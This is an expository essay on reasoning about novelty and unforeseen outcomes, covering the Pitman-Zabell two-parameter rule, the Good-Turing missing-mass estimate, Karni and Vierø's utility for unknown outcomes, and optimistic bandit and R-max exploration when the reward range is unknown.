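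In a longer example from Zabell, ten observations belong to species 5, 2, 6, 1, 2, 3, 5, 1, 1 and 2. Two species occur once, one occurs twice and two occur three times. Any other sequence of ten observations with this tally is equally probable, whatever its order and whichever species it contains.

The mathematician J. F. C. Kingman proved that an agent with such beliefs about an endless series of pulls reasons as if each pull were an independent draw from a fixed but unknown distribution. It follows that every new kind of outcome either never returns or returns infinitely often.

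### The two-parameter rule

Partition exchangeability alone doesn't settle how likely the next pull is to be new. Three further assumptions do so, apart from two constants:

- The agent rules out no grouping in advance.
- Its probability for a familiar kind depends only on how often that kind has occurred and on the number of pulls.
- Its probability for a new kind depends only on how many kinds have occurred and on the number of pulls.

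Zabell later proved that these assumptions lead to a rule that also appears in Pitman (1995), *Exchangeable and partially exchangeable random partitions*. After T pulls showing k kinds, the probabilities for the next pull are:

- a new kind: (αk + θ)/(T + θ)
- a particular kind seen n times: (n − α)/(T + θ)

Here α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α. A higher θ means the agent expects more novelty from the start, and a higher α means each new kind raises its expectation of further new kinds by more. The rule subtracts α from the count of each of the k familiar kinds and adds the total, αk, to the weight for a new kind, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

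Schipper pictures the rule as an urn that at first contains only a black ball of weight θ. The chance of drawing a ball is proportional to its weight. When the agent draws a coloured ball, it returns the ball and adds another of the same colour. Drawing a black ball represents meeting something new. The agent then returns the black ball and adds a ball of a new colour with weight 1 − α and another black ball with weight α.

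Suppose θ is 1 and the agent has made ten pulls, so the urn's total weight is 11. If α is 0, the black weight is still 1, and the chance of something new is 1/11, or about 0.09, however many kinds have appeared. If α is 0.5, the black weight grows with the number of kinds that have appeared. After four kinds it is 3, so the chance is 3/11, or about 0.27. After nine kinds it is 5.5, so the chance is 1/2.

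The gap widens over time. In a thousand pulls, an agent with θ = 1 should expect to meet between seven and eight kinds of outcome if α is 0, and about 69 if α is 0.5.

When something new appears, the rule keeps the ratios between the old kinds' probabilities unchanged, as reverse Bayesianism requires, but it also sets the new kind's probability. Suppose a lever has paid 0 six times and 1 four times, and the eleventh pull drops a token worth 10. With θ = 1 and α = 0, the token's probability becomes 1/12, and the known outcomes contribute about 1.17 to the value of the next pull. With α = 0.5, the token's probability is half as large, and the known outcomes contribute about 0.71. In both cases the agent should prefer this lever to one that averages 0.5, unless it expects the unseen outcomes to be bad.

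### Where the parameters come from

Before the first pull, the agent's estimate depends only on its chosen parameters. The first outcome is certain to be new, and the chance that the second is also new is (α + θ)/(1 + θ). With α = 0, this chance is about 0.01 if θ is 0.01 and about 0.99 if θ is 100.

Schipper recovers the parameters from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose the first of three pulls gave one outcome and the next two both gave a second outcome. Suppose also that a risk-neutral agent would pay at most 0.5 for a bet that returns 1 if the fourth pull is new, and at most 0.125 for a bet that returns 1 if it repeats the first. Only α = 0.5 and θ = 1 fit both prices. An observer can therefore measure what the agent believes about novelty, but the method doesn't help an agent that has no idea what to pay for the bets.

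Experience removes the problem only slowly. After 1,000 pulls with α = 0, the chance of something new is about 0.001 if θ is 1 and 0.09 if θ is 100. The second chance is about ninety times the first, which matters a great deal if the new thing could be worth 1,000.

### De Morgan, Ewens and a known number of kinds

The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a special case of the rule in 1838. The standard method at the time was Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an outcome seen n times in T draws a probability of (n + 1)/(T + t), where t is the number of possible outcomes. Laplace's rule gives zero probability to any outcome that isn't on the list. De Morgan added one more possibility, for "sorts not yet come out", and gave it a probability of 1/(T + t + 1). An agent that starts out knowing about payments of 0 and 1, and then pulls the lever ten times, would give a probability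 of 1/13 to a different payment on the next pull. If the agent starts with no list, t is 0 and the probability is 1/(T + 1), which is the two-parameter rule with α = 0 and θ = 1.

De Morgan did not justify his rule, but Zabell argues that it is not arbitrary. It can be derived from a standard prior that treats t kinds alike. If t grows without limit while the weight on each kind shrinks so that the total weight approaches θ, the chance of a new kind becomes θ/(T + θ). De Morgan's rule is the case θ = 1. The geneticist Warren Ewens arrived at the same model in 1972 while studying populations, where the new kinds are mutations.

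Under Ewens's rule, α is always 0, so the number of past surprises doesn't affect the chance of another. That chance is the same after ten pulls that found nine kinds as after ten pulls that found one. An agent that accepts Grant and Quiggin's argument and treats more past surprises as stronger evidence of future ones therefore needs an α above 0 or uncertainty about θ.

Pitman also allows α to be negative if θ = −mα for some whole number m, which describes an environment with exactly m kinds of outcome. For a die with six unfamiliar faces, α = −1 and θ = 6 make the chance of a new face (6 − k)/(T + 6). After ten throws showing four faces, the chance is 1/8, and once all six faces have appeared it is 0. Each discovery here makes another one less likely. So whether a surprise is evidence for or against more surprises depends on what the agent already believes about its environment.

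### The Good-Turing estimate

Another method, the Good-Turing estimate, doesn't require choosing parameters. It estimates the total probability of everything not yet seen, which statisticians call the missing mass, as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of draws. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating the missing mass to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

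If ten pulls gave one outcome seven times and three others once each, the estimate is 3/10. If the ten pulls instead gave two outcomes three times each and two others twice each, the estimate is 0. The two-parameter rule with θ = 1 and α = 0.5 gives 3/11 in both cases, because four different outcomes appeared in each.

It seems right that the two records should lead to different predictions. Zabell makes a similar point with a die that favours one unknown face and is equally likely to land on each of the other five. Suppose face 1 comes up 20 times in 100 throws. If every other face came up 16 times, face 1 is probably the favoured one, and its probability is about 0.2. If face 2 came up 40 times, face 1 is probably one of the five ordinary faces, and the best estimate of its probability is the average frequency of those five, 0.12. The estimate for face 1 therefore depends on the counts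 of the other faces, which the two-parameter rule doesn't allow.

The Good-Turing estimate works because it measures how often a pull's outcome would have been new to an agent that had seen only the other nine pulls. An outcome would have been new exactly when it occurred once in the ten pulls, and the estimate is the share of pulls with such outcomes. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) therefore identifies it with a leave-one-out estimate, a standard way of testing predictions. Strictly, it estimates the chance of novelty after nine pulls instead of ten, so on average it is a little too high. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) puts this excess at less than 1/T.

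The argument needs no assumption about which outcomes are common or rare, but the standard guarantees, as *NOVA* (2026) states them, require every draw to be independent and to come from the same distribution. The estimate is also unreliable when draws are few. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its expected squared error after T draws is between 0.6080/T and 0.6179/T in the worst case, or a typical error of about 0.08 after 100 draws. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), a paper on when to stop rerunning a program that sorts data into clusters, warns that a rule based on this estimate alone may stop too early.

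The Good-Turing estimate can mislead an agent looking for rare prizes. After ten payments of 0.4 in a row, the estimate is 0, even if the lever pays 10 one time in twenty. More pulls would help with that lever, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* reports that, without some restriction on the distribution, no method can guarantee that the ratio between the estimate and the true missing mass approaches 1. An agent may therefore know that the chance of seeing something new is below 1% but be unable to tell whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million.

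### Entering new territory

An agent that moves around usually doesn't get independent draws. Suppose a building has 1,000 rooms, and at each step the agent has a 99% chance of staying where it is and a 1% chance of moving to a room picked at random. After 100 steps it has probably seen about two rooms, many times each, so hardly any room appears exactly once in its record. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore below 0.01 on average.

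This estimate isn't far off for the next step, because the agent will probably stay where it is. But it is badly wrong about how much of the building is still unseen, which is more than 99% of the rooms. *Just Wing It* (2024) proves that the estimate has this kind of error in "sticky" environments with many equally common states, and develops a different estimator for sequences in which each draw depends on the last.

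A better estimator doesn't solve the problem of a door that leads to a different building, because the agent has drawn only from the old building and the mathematics doesn't connect those draws to the new one. Schipper accepts that his rule assumes similar circumstances, and thinks that whether circumstances are similar is a matter of perspective. An inventor can rightly insist that her discovery was unique, while an agency that funds many research projects can treat them all as similar.

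An agent can sometimes take the agency's perspective by counting buildings instead of rooms. If it has entered ten buildings and found something new in nearly all of them, it has good reason to expect something new in the eleventh. An agent leaving its first building has only one observation of this kind. The method still assumes that the eleventh building is like the others in the relevant way, but this is a weaker assumption than that its rooms are like the rooms the agent has already seen.

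Schipper also notes that his rule requires an agent to expect novelty from the start and to believe that an endless series of pulls would bring infinitely many new kinds. The rule therefore doesn't describe an agent that assumes its list is complete until the first surprise, or one that thinks there might be finitely many kinds but doesn't know how many.

### Novelty without a value

A black ball can stand for a jackpot or for a broken machine. The economist Ulrich Witt objected that models like Zabell's cover only the mildest kind of novelty, in which everyone knows beforehand what each possible result would mean. Schipper replies that the agent in his model does not know the possible results beforehand, but he concedes that his model does not describe what those results mean. He calls it a theory of "the occurrences of novelty" rather than of novelties themselves.

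*NOVA* deals with a practical version of this problem in AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, many of which may be invalid. The Good-Turing estimate covers new candidates whether or not they are valid, so it gives only an upper bound on the chance that the next candidate is both new and valid.

*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* restricts the Good-Turing estimate to a region selected after seeing the data. The estimate is then the number of kinds in the region that have occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of draws. An agent that wants to estimate the chance of good surprises alone would naturally select every reward above the highest it has received so far. The estimate for that region is always 0, even if the lever can give higher rewards, because the agent has received no reward in it.

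## Putting a value on an outcome nobody can describe

A patient with high cholesterol has to choose between two drugs. Doctors have prescribed the old one for years, and it succeeds with probability 0.75 and otherwise fails. The new one succeeds with probability 0.7, fails with probability 0.2, and does something nobody has foreseen with probability 0.1. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the old drug is worth 0.75, and the new drug is worth 0.7 plus 0.1 times the value of an outcome nobody can describe. The patient might estimate the 0.1 from a record of past surprises, but also needs a value for that outcome.

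### A utility for "none of the above"

Karni and Vierø (2014) show in *Awareness of Unawareness* how a person's choices could reveal that number. They add a catch-all outcome, x, to the list of known ones. It may stand for one undiscovered outcome, many, or none. In the drug example, x stands for the whole result of taking the drug, so if a patient's cholesterol falls but the patient also gets a previously unknown side effect, the result counts as x, not as a success.

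Each state lists what both drugs would do, so three possible results for each drug make nine states:

| State | Old drug | New drug | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | success | success | 0.525 |
| s2 | failure | success | 0.175 |
| s3 | success | failure | 0.15 |
| s4 | failure | failure | 0.05 |
| s5 | x | success | 0 |
| s6 | x | failure | 0 |
| s7 | success | x | 0.075 |
| s8 | failure | x | 0.025 |
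| s9 | x | x | 0 |

The probabilities match the patient's figures if the two drugs' results are independent. Three states have zero probability because the patient is sure that the old drug won't produce an unforeseen outcome.

Economists often infer what people value from the options they choose, which requires options that someone could deliver. In states s1 to s4, neither drug does anything new, so nobody would know what to hand over for a bet that pays "something new". In s5 to s9, something new appears, and whoever offered the bet can deliver it, whatever it is. Karni and Vierø therefore let bets pay x only in those five states.

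This is also why they don't simply add x to the outcomes in a standard model. People would then have to say how much they would like to receive x for certain, without knowing what it was. The model's states are also fixed from the start, so it has no event "something new turns up" that a person could give a probability to.

We find the value of x by comparing bets that differ only in s5 to s9. Suppose one bet gives the patient the new result if one appears, and another gives a lottery with probability α of success and 1 − α of failure. If the patient is indifferent between them when α is 0.3, the utility of x, written u\*(x), is 0.3.

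The value can also lie outside the range of known outcomes. A patient who thinks x is better than success can compare a sure success with a lottery that gives x with probability α and failure otherwise. If the patient is indifferent at α = 0.1, u\*(x) is 1/α, or 10. A patient who thinks x is worse than failure can instead compare a sure failure with a lottery that gives success with probability α and x otherwise. If this patient is indifferent at α = 0.9, u\*(x) is −α/(1 − α), or −9.

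Karni and Vierø prove that a person whose choices meet their conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, with u\*(x) as one extra number. Most of the conditions are standard. One condition, separability, requires that how the person ranks payoffs in s5 to s9 not depend on what the bets pay in s1 to s4. Without it, x could have a different utility in every bet.

The new drug is therefore worth 0.7 + 0.1u\*(x), and it beats the old one only if u\*(x) exceeds 0.5. The patient only needs to judge whether the unforeseen result is better or worse than an even chance of success, without giving it an exact value.

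The threshold depends heavily on how likely the surprise is. If the new drug still succeeds with probability 0.7 but the chance of a surprise is only 0.01, u\*(x) has to exceed 5. If the chance is 0.001, it has to exceed 50. A patient who can't imagine a side effect fifty times as good as a cure can then take the old drug without assigning x a value.

Someone watching the patient could also work out that x is affecting the decision. Suppose the patient would rather bet on the new drug succeeding than on the old one, but takes the old one. These choices would contradict each other if success and failure were the only possible results, but they make sense if the patient fears something unforeseen. For example, if the new drug has a 0.8 chance of success and a 0.1 chance of a surprise, taking the old drug implies that u\*(x) is below −0.5.

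Karni and Vierø read u\*(x) as an attitude toward the unknown, with a high value showing excitement and a low one showing fear. One could also read it as an estimate of how good the unforeseen result will be. The mathematics is the same, but an estimate can be wrong, while it is hard to see what would make a patient's fear wrong. An agent that wants to know how it should choose needs the estimate.

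### When some surprises look better than others

A single number for x treats every surprise alike, which seems too crude. Unforeseen effects have included disasters, but also the one that led to the drug sildenafil being sold as Viagra. The main example in *Lost in objective translation* (Vierø, 2022) is a person choosing between two COVID-19 vaccines with identical scientific descriptions. This person expects any unforeseen effect of the first to be good and any unforeseen effect of the second to be bad, so they prefer the first vaccine to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the second.

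Someone who values two unknowns differently can look irrational to an observer who goes by the descriptions. The observer sees the person prefer one vaccine to no vaccine, but no vaccine to another that is described the same way. Suppose both vaccines have the new drug's odds and going without is worth 0.75. If the person values the first unknown at 0.8 and the second at 0.2, the vaccines are worth 0.78 and 0.72, which produces this ranking.

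Vierø therefore lets the value of the unknown depend on both the action and the state. She also gives a test for whether a person needs more than one such value. If two options have the same known result in every state except one, where both give something new, anyone who strictly prefers one option must expect its surprise to differ from the other's. The test can't show how many kinds of surprise the person imagines, because a middling kind is equivalent to a lottery between the best and the worst.

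Karni and Vierø describe a 2015 model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin that makes a cruder distinction. Every surprise in the model is either better or worse than all ordinary outcomes. Any action that could bring a good surprise beats every action that couldn't, and any action that could bring a bad surprise loses to every action that couldn't. The patient would only have to decide which kind of surprise the new drug might bring. That decision would settle the choice even if the surprise had one chance in a billion, because the model doesn't assign probabilities to surprises.

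Vierø's version avoids this, but because it has a separate value for every action and state, it can fit almost any preference between options that might bring surprises. It describes the vaccine chooser accurately, but it can't be used to decide which vaccine to prefer.

### After the surprise

Suppose the new drug causes a side effect nobody had heard of. The patient now knows of three possible results, x now means "none of these three", and the nine states become sixteen. Karni and Vierø keep the probability ratios among the states that the patient could already describe fully, as reverse Bayesianism requires. They also keep the ratios among the old states that contained x, each of which has now split, but they let probability move between the two groups.

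The discovery can therefore leave the patient expecting either fewer surprises or more. When explorers charted unknown regions of the Earth, less remained to find. The discovery of the structure of DNA settled some questions in biology but raised so many others that people could reasonably feel more ignorant than before.

The theory does not connect the old u\*(x) with the utility of what the patient found. A patient who assigned x a utility of 0.5 and then suffers an outcome worth −10 has broken no rule, and may assign 0.5 to the new x as well.

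The theory assumes that the discovery leaves the patient's attitude to ordinary risks unchanged. A patient who preferred one lottery between success and failure to another must still prefer it after the discovery. Karni and Vierø report that experiments on this have given conflicting results. Wenjun Ma and Burkhard Schipper exposed people to unawareness and could not reject the hypothesis that their risk preferences stayed the same. Friederike Mengel, Elias Tsakas and Alexander Vostroknutov found that risk preferences did change after people had experienced an environment whose possible states they did not fully know.

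Ma and Schipper explain the difference by suggesting that participants in the other team's experiment probably still suspected they were missing something when they made their later choices. They might then have been reacting to the unknown rather than to the stated risks. For example, someone who doesn't mind risk should prefer an even chance of 1 or 0 to a sure 0.45. But if they suspect a 10% chance of some unlisted result, and value it at −0.5, the lottery is worth only 0.4 to them. They would then take the sure 0.45 because they distrust the list of outcomes, but their choice would look like dislike of risk.

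This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. Ma and Schipper called their own result preliminary, and failing to detect a change is weak evidence that there was none. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to convince participants that their current list was complete, which may be difficult when they have just learned that an earlier one was incomplete.

### The value of being surprised

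The patient makes only one choice. For an agent that keeps acting, a discovery also matters because of what the agent can do afterwards. The first token a machine drops may be worth nothing by itself, but an agent that learns what the token opens can keep collecting prizes.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) puts a value on the discovery itself. Its agent has one or more causal models, which are sets of equations for how some things depend on others, and gives each model a probability. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, counting a reward one step later at a fraction δ of its value. It may try an inferior action to learn which model is right. But in the basic version, it is certain that one of its models is right, no matter how many earlier models it has had to abandon.

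They illustrate the danger with an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before every sunrise, believing that the sun would not rise without it. Each sunrise seems to confirm the belief, but the sun would rise anyway. The tribe values a day with the ritual at 9 and a day without it at 0, so it never skips the ritual. Skipping it is the only action that would reveal the mistake, but the tribe is certain what would happen and so sees nothing to learn from it. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the best action, given the agent's beliefs, produces nothing that would change those beliefs.

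The other example is a colonial governor in India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects a result worth −1, compared with −2 if he does nothing. Local people start breeding cobras for the money, many of the snakes escape, and the result is worth −5. The governor is as certain as the tribe and no more interested in exploring. He discovers his error because the policy he thinks best happens to reveal it.

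An agent can also keep a false belief without ever reaching a steady state. Suppose that two levers each pay 1 half the time, but the agent thinks that one pays three times in four and the other half the time, and doesn't know which is which. If it pulls the right-hand lever for long enough, the payments look like those of the worse lever, so it switches to the left. The same thing happens there, and it switches back. Halpern and colleagues show that this goes on forever. The agent loses nothing, since the levers are equally good, but no payment is impossible under either of its models, so nothing forces it to look for a third model.

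To describe an agent that suspects its models are incomplete, they add two quantities. The first, ξ(a), is the chance that action a produces something that none of the agent's models can explain. The second, v\*, is the agent's guess at the total value, now and later, of having its view of the world overturned. The value of an action becomes

Val\*(a) = ξ(a)v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (expected reward now + δ × expected value of the best later choices)

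A separate rule updates ξ after each observation, and the agent uses its known models to calculate everything in the last bracket.

The tribe example shows how large these numbers must be before an agent explores. Suppose that δ is 0.9, so performing the ritual every day forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. The tribe considers skipping one day, and would return to the ritual for good if the sun failed to rise. Under its own models, skipping forfeits one day's reward and is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. If the tribe allows for a surprise, skipping is worth ξv\* + (1 − ξ)81, which is more than 90 only if v\* exceeds 81 + 9/ξ. So v\* must be above 171 if the tribe thinks the chance of a surprise is 10%, and above 981 if it thinks the chance is 1%.

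The true value of the discovery is much smaller. If a sunrise is worth 10 and the ritual is worth −1, a tribe that learns the truth gets 10 a day, or 100 in total. Even with the correct v\* of 100, it would skip the ritual only if it put the chance of a surprise at 47% or more. A tribe that has seen the sun rise after every ritual on record is unlikely to put it that high. An agent that suspects its models are incomplete will therefore explore only if it suspects this strongly or expects a large reward from being wrong.

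Halpern and colleagues remark that novelty becomes attractive only when the familiar options are poor, but what counts as poor depends on v\*. With a v\* of 1,000, the tribe would give up a good routine for a 1% chance of a surprise. The model also uses the same v\* for every action, so it has the weakness that Vierø, one of its authors, found in u\*(x). An agent that expects good surprises from one action and bad ones from another can't express this through ξ alone.

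### Giving new states the average value

A computer program that learns by trial and error needs a starting value for a new state as soon as it arrives there. Zhu and colleagues use the average of the states it already knows. Their agent learns over T episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions. It always knows all the actions but starts with only some of the states on its list. It keeps an upper estimate of each listed state's value, meaning the total reward still obtainable from there, and works as follows:

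1. Every state on the initial list gets an upper estimate of H.
2. In a listed state, the agent takes the action with the highest upper estimate. In an unlisted one, it takes the action with the highest average estimate across the listed states.
3. After the episode, it adds the new states to the list and gives each of them the average values of the states that were there before.
4. It then revises its estimates for the actions it took, using the reward it received and the estimated value of the next state. It adds a bonus that shrinks as it repeats an action in the same state.

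The bonus and the high starting values make the agent try things it knows little about. The agent's regret, with a probability of at least 1 − δ (δ here is the permitted chance of failure, and no longer a discount), is at most of order

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

if one ignores constants and logarithms. This grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The first two terms are the known bound for the same method when the agent has the full list of states from the start. The third is the extra cost of having to discover some of them.

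Zhu and colleagues describe the result as matching the best methods that don't face unknown states. It grows with T at the same rate as theirs, but its third term is √(HS/A) times its first, so the third term is larger unless there are at least H × S actions. With 10 steps and 100 states, the third term is about 14 times the first if there are 5 actions, and the two are equal if there are 1,000.

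The guarantee also depends on two strong assumptions about the environment. One is that every action in every state has some minimum chance of leading to every other state, including those the agent doesn't know about. With 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and a δ of 0.1, the minimum is about 0.34% per step. In an environment of 100 states, the agent therefore has about a one-in-three chance at every step of moving to a state picked uniformly at random, whatever it does. It will probably come across any given state within the first 100 episodes, so it never has to decide whether to look for unknown ones.

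The other assumption, the homeland condition, is that with probability at least 1 − δ/3, the best total reward obtainable from any unlisted state is no higher than the average for the listed states. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so the most valuable state is almost certainly on the list already.

This is a strong assumption. If the values of known and hidden states are independent draws from the same symmetric distribution, and the agent knows many states, each hidden state has about an even chance of beating the known average. With ten hidden states, the chance that none does is about one in a thousand. The condition requires that chance to be about 97% when δ is 0.1. Zhu and colleagues call exploration in such environments "high-risk, high-gain" and say a very valuable target may still exist, but their condition leaves at most a δ/3 chance of one.

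If the condition is false, the agent may never recover, because the algorithm can lower a state's upper estimate but never raise it. Suppose that by the time the agent finds a state worth 9, its upper estimates for the listed states have fallen to an average of 2. The new state starts with an upper estimate of 2, and no number of later visits can raise it to 9. An early discovery does less harm, because the listed states' estimates are still near H.

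Zhu and colleagues call the average "noninformative" because the agent knows nothing about the new state. They defend it by showing that anything lower can fail. If every step in every state gives a reward of 1, every state is worth H at the start of an episode, and 90% of the average would be too little for a new one. This shows that the average is the lowest safe starting value if the homeland condition holds, but not that it is neutral. The average also depends on how the agent divides up what it knows. Two rooms worth 8 and 2 average 5, but if the agent counts the better room as two states, one with the light on and one with it off, the average rises to 6.

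The guarantee also depends on the limit on rewards, although the definitions allow any real number. One step in the proof requires that no reward be larger than 1 in absolute value. If a new state gave a reward of 50, the agent would still never value that state above H, because it assumes that rewards in unknown states stay within the same limit.

### Do unforeseen effects cancel out?

None of these models determines what u\*(x), v\* or the value of a new state should be. The first two take this value from the agent, and the third takes it from an assumption about the environment. One natural response is that the agent has no idea whether the unforeseen will be good or bad, so the possibilities cancel out and it can ignore them.

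For the patient, "ignore them" could mean at least three things. Leaving out the unforeseen result and rescaling the other probabilities gives the new drug 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so the patient should take it. Counting the unforeseen result as 0 gives the new drug 0.7, so the patient should take the old one. Assuming that good and bad surprises balance around the midpoint between success and failure gives 0.75, which is a tie. All three sound neutral, but they set u\*(x) to about 0.78, 0 and 0.5 respectively.

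Cancelling works better when both options are equally likely to produce a surprise. If a second new drug has the same 0.1 chance of an unforeseen result but succeeds with probability 0.72, it beats the first whatever u\*(x) is. This requires the two surprises to be equally likely and equally good on average, and the vaccine example shows that people may have reasons to deny that they are equally good.

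The strongest attack on cancelling comes from a debate about how to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that people with this aim can't conceive of many of the futures that matter to it. He proposes an expected value that includes the effects one is unaware of, and concludes that nobody can say which of two strategies has the higher one. The answer depends on how one fills in the gaps, and choosing one reasonable way over another would be arbitrary. He concludes that someone with no other reason to prefer either strategy should suspend judgment.

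On this view, having no idea whether the unforeseen effects will be good or bad is different from knowing that they balance. People often have some reasons to expect good surprises and some to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them. A patient who thought the two drugs were exactly equal would choose the new one if its chance of success rose from 0.7 to 0.701, but a patient who had no idea what to expect from the side effects would still be undecided.

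This seems right about cancelling, but whether it leads to suspended judgment depends on the numbers. Suppose the patient considers any u\*(x) from −1 to 2 reasonable. The new drug is then worth anything from 0.6 to 0.9, and the old drug's 0.75 lies in between, so neither drug is better on every reasonable value. If the chance of a surprise is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the new drug is worth between 0.699 and 0.702, so the old one is better on every reasonable value, even though the patient is just as ignorant about x.

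*The Train to Arbitraryland* makes a related objection to DiGiovanni, that it is unclear at what stage a person's understanding of a decision becomes too coarse for a best guess to be trustworthy. DiGiovanni recognises a version of this problem, but thinks that stage comes well before anything as ambitious as the good of everyone. The essay appeared during a competition for critiques of such arguments, which attracted 76 entries. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that Elliott Thornley won first prize, but that the judges withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their decision is not independent evidence that the argument withstood the critiques.

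An agent with a good record of past surprises can estimate u\*(x) from how they turned out. If 99 unforeseen drug effects were each worth 0.6 to the patients who had them, 0.6 is a reasonable value for the next, and the patient should take the new drug. But if the hundredth is worth −100, the average falls to about −0.41 and the old drug is better. Without a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, no record is long enough to rule out another surprise of that size.

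## What it costs not to know the highest possible reward

Learning agents commonly handle rewards they have not seen with optimism, treating untried options as if they were as good as the evidence and the known limits allow. When an agent tries one, it either finds something valuable or learns something and can move on. But an agent can't assume the best without some idea of how good that could be. Hadiji (2020), in *On some adaptivity questions in multi-armed bandits*, gives the example of someone panning for gold, who picks a spot on a river each day and doesn't know the most that a single day could yield. Most standard methods need a figure for this maximum, and guessing too high or too low can cause problems.

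### How optimistic methods use the limit

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, give a simple optimistic rule for bandit problems called UCB1, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". After trying each lever once, the agent always pulls the one with the highest score:

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of pulls and n is the number of pulls of that lever. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the agent pulls that lever and grows slowly while the agent pulls others.

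If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the chance that a lever's observed average falls short of its true mean by more than the bonus is at most 1/t⁴. The best lever's score is therefore almost never below its true mean, and a worse lever can't stay ahead for long because each pull reduces its bonus. Auer and colleagues prove that a lever whose mean is Δ below the best gets at most 8 ln t/Δ² pulls on average, plus a constant smaller than 5. If the right lever always gives 0.4 and the left one averages 0.5, the right lever gets, on average, at most about 11,000 of the first million pulls.

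If rewards can go up to L instead of 1, the agent has to multiply the bonus by L, which multiplies this bound by L². With a limit of 1, the agent pulls the worse, right-hand lever about 250 times in the first 1,000 pulls. With a limit of 10, it pulls that lever about 470 times, so it has barely begun to prefer the better one.

R-max, an algorithm from Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, applies optimism to Markov decision processes. The agent keeps a model of its environment with one extra, imaginary state, where every action gives the maximum reward forever. It works as follows:

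1. At first, the model treats every action in every state as leading to the imaginary state.
2. The agent works out the best plan for the next T steps according to the model, and follows it.
3. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the fiction with the transitions it has observed, and plans again.

The agent never has to decide whether to explore. If its plan uses only actions it knows well, the model's estimate of the plan's value is roughly correct, and the plan is near the best possible because the model's estimates for the alternatives are never too low. Otherwise, the plan leads to an action the agent doesn't know well, and the agent learns something. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that whenever the agent's average reward falls short of the best by more than α, the agent has at least an α/Rmax chance of reaching an action it doesn't know well within T steps,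 where Rmax is the maximum reward.

A higher limit therefore weakens the guarantee. It also raises the number of tries that count as "often enough", which grows with the cube of N × T × Rmax/ε, where N is the number of states and ε is the allowed error. With 10 states, 10 steps, an error of 0.1 and a limit of 1, the formula requires 64 billion tries of each action in each state. With a limit of 10, it requires a thousand times as many. These are worst-case figures, and Brafman and Tennenholtz doubt that such bounds are a useful guide in practice.

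### When the assumed limit is wrong

An R-max agent whose assumed limit is too low may never explore. If it assumes no reward exceeds 0.45 and already knows an action that gives 0.5, the imaginary state looks worse than that action, so it never tries any other. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume the agent knows the true limit. They suspect it could instead start with a guess and raise it as higher rewards appear, but warn that too low a guess may not lead the agent to explore.

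One could deliberately set the limit too high. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) describes an agent whose model includes a "garden of Eden" state that may give more than any real reward. The model starts as if each action had already led to Eden once. If it estimates probabilities from simple frequencies, Eden has a probability of 1/(n + 1) after n real tries. Suppose each step in Eden gives 10 and the agent discounts future rewards by 10% a step. Eden is then worth 100, and after 99 tries of an action it still adds about 1 to that action's estimated value. If real rewards are below 0.1 a step, this is more than the agent could ever collect from them, so the agent keeps exploring long after it has any reason to.

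In *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*, Hadiji and Stoltz (2020) tested UCB rules that assumed different scales of reward. Each run had 100,000 pulls and ten arms, one averaging 0.6 and the others 0.5, in units that varied from 0.01 to 10. Rules that assumed far too large a scale chose almost at random, which loses 0.09 of a unit per pull compared with always choosing the best arm, or about 9,000 units over a run.

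When rewards varied widely, assuming a scale 10 or 100 times too small also produced regret that grew in proportion to the number of pulls. A few unlucky rewards are enough to make such an agent give up on the best arm. But when rewards varied little, a scale 10 times too small improved the results, and only a scale 100 times too small did serious harm. A low guess can therefore help if rewards vary little, but an agent that hasn't explored doesn't know whether they do.

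### A prize that hundreds of pulls can miss

Because the plate limits payments to 1, a right lever that is better than the left one would pay 0.4 on 25 pulls in a row only about 1% of the time. After such a run, the agent can safely give up on the right lever.

Without the plate, the lever could pay 200.4 once in 1,000 pulls and 0.4 otherwise. It would then average 0.6, which makes it the better lever, but 500 pulls would miss the prize about 61% of the time. More pulls would help against this particular prize, but the agent can't know that this is the prize to look for. For any probability p, a lever that pays 0.4 + 0.2/p with probability p, and 0.4 otherwise, averages exactly 0.6:

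| Chance of the prize per pull | Prize | Chance that 500 pulls miss it | Pulls needed to cut that chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20.4 | 0.7% | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200.4 | 61% | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000.4 | 95% | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 200,000.4 | 99.95% | about 4.6 million |

The four levers are equally valuable, and an agent that dismisses any one of them loses 0.1 per pull. However many times the agent has pulled the lever, it would probably have missed some prize further down the table.

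### Two guarantees that conflict

Hadiji and Stoltz used levers like these to prove that an agent unavoidably does worse when it doesn't know the range of its rewards. They consider two kinds of guarantee for an agent that knows its rewards lie between two numbers, m and M, but doesn't know either number.

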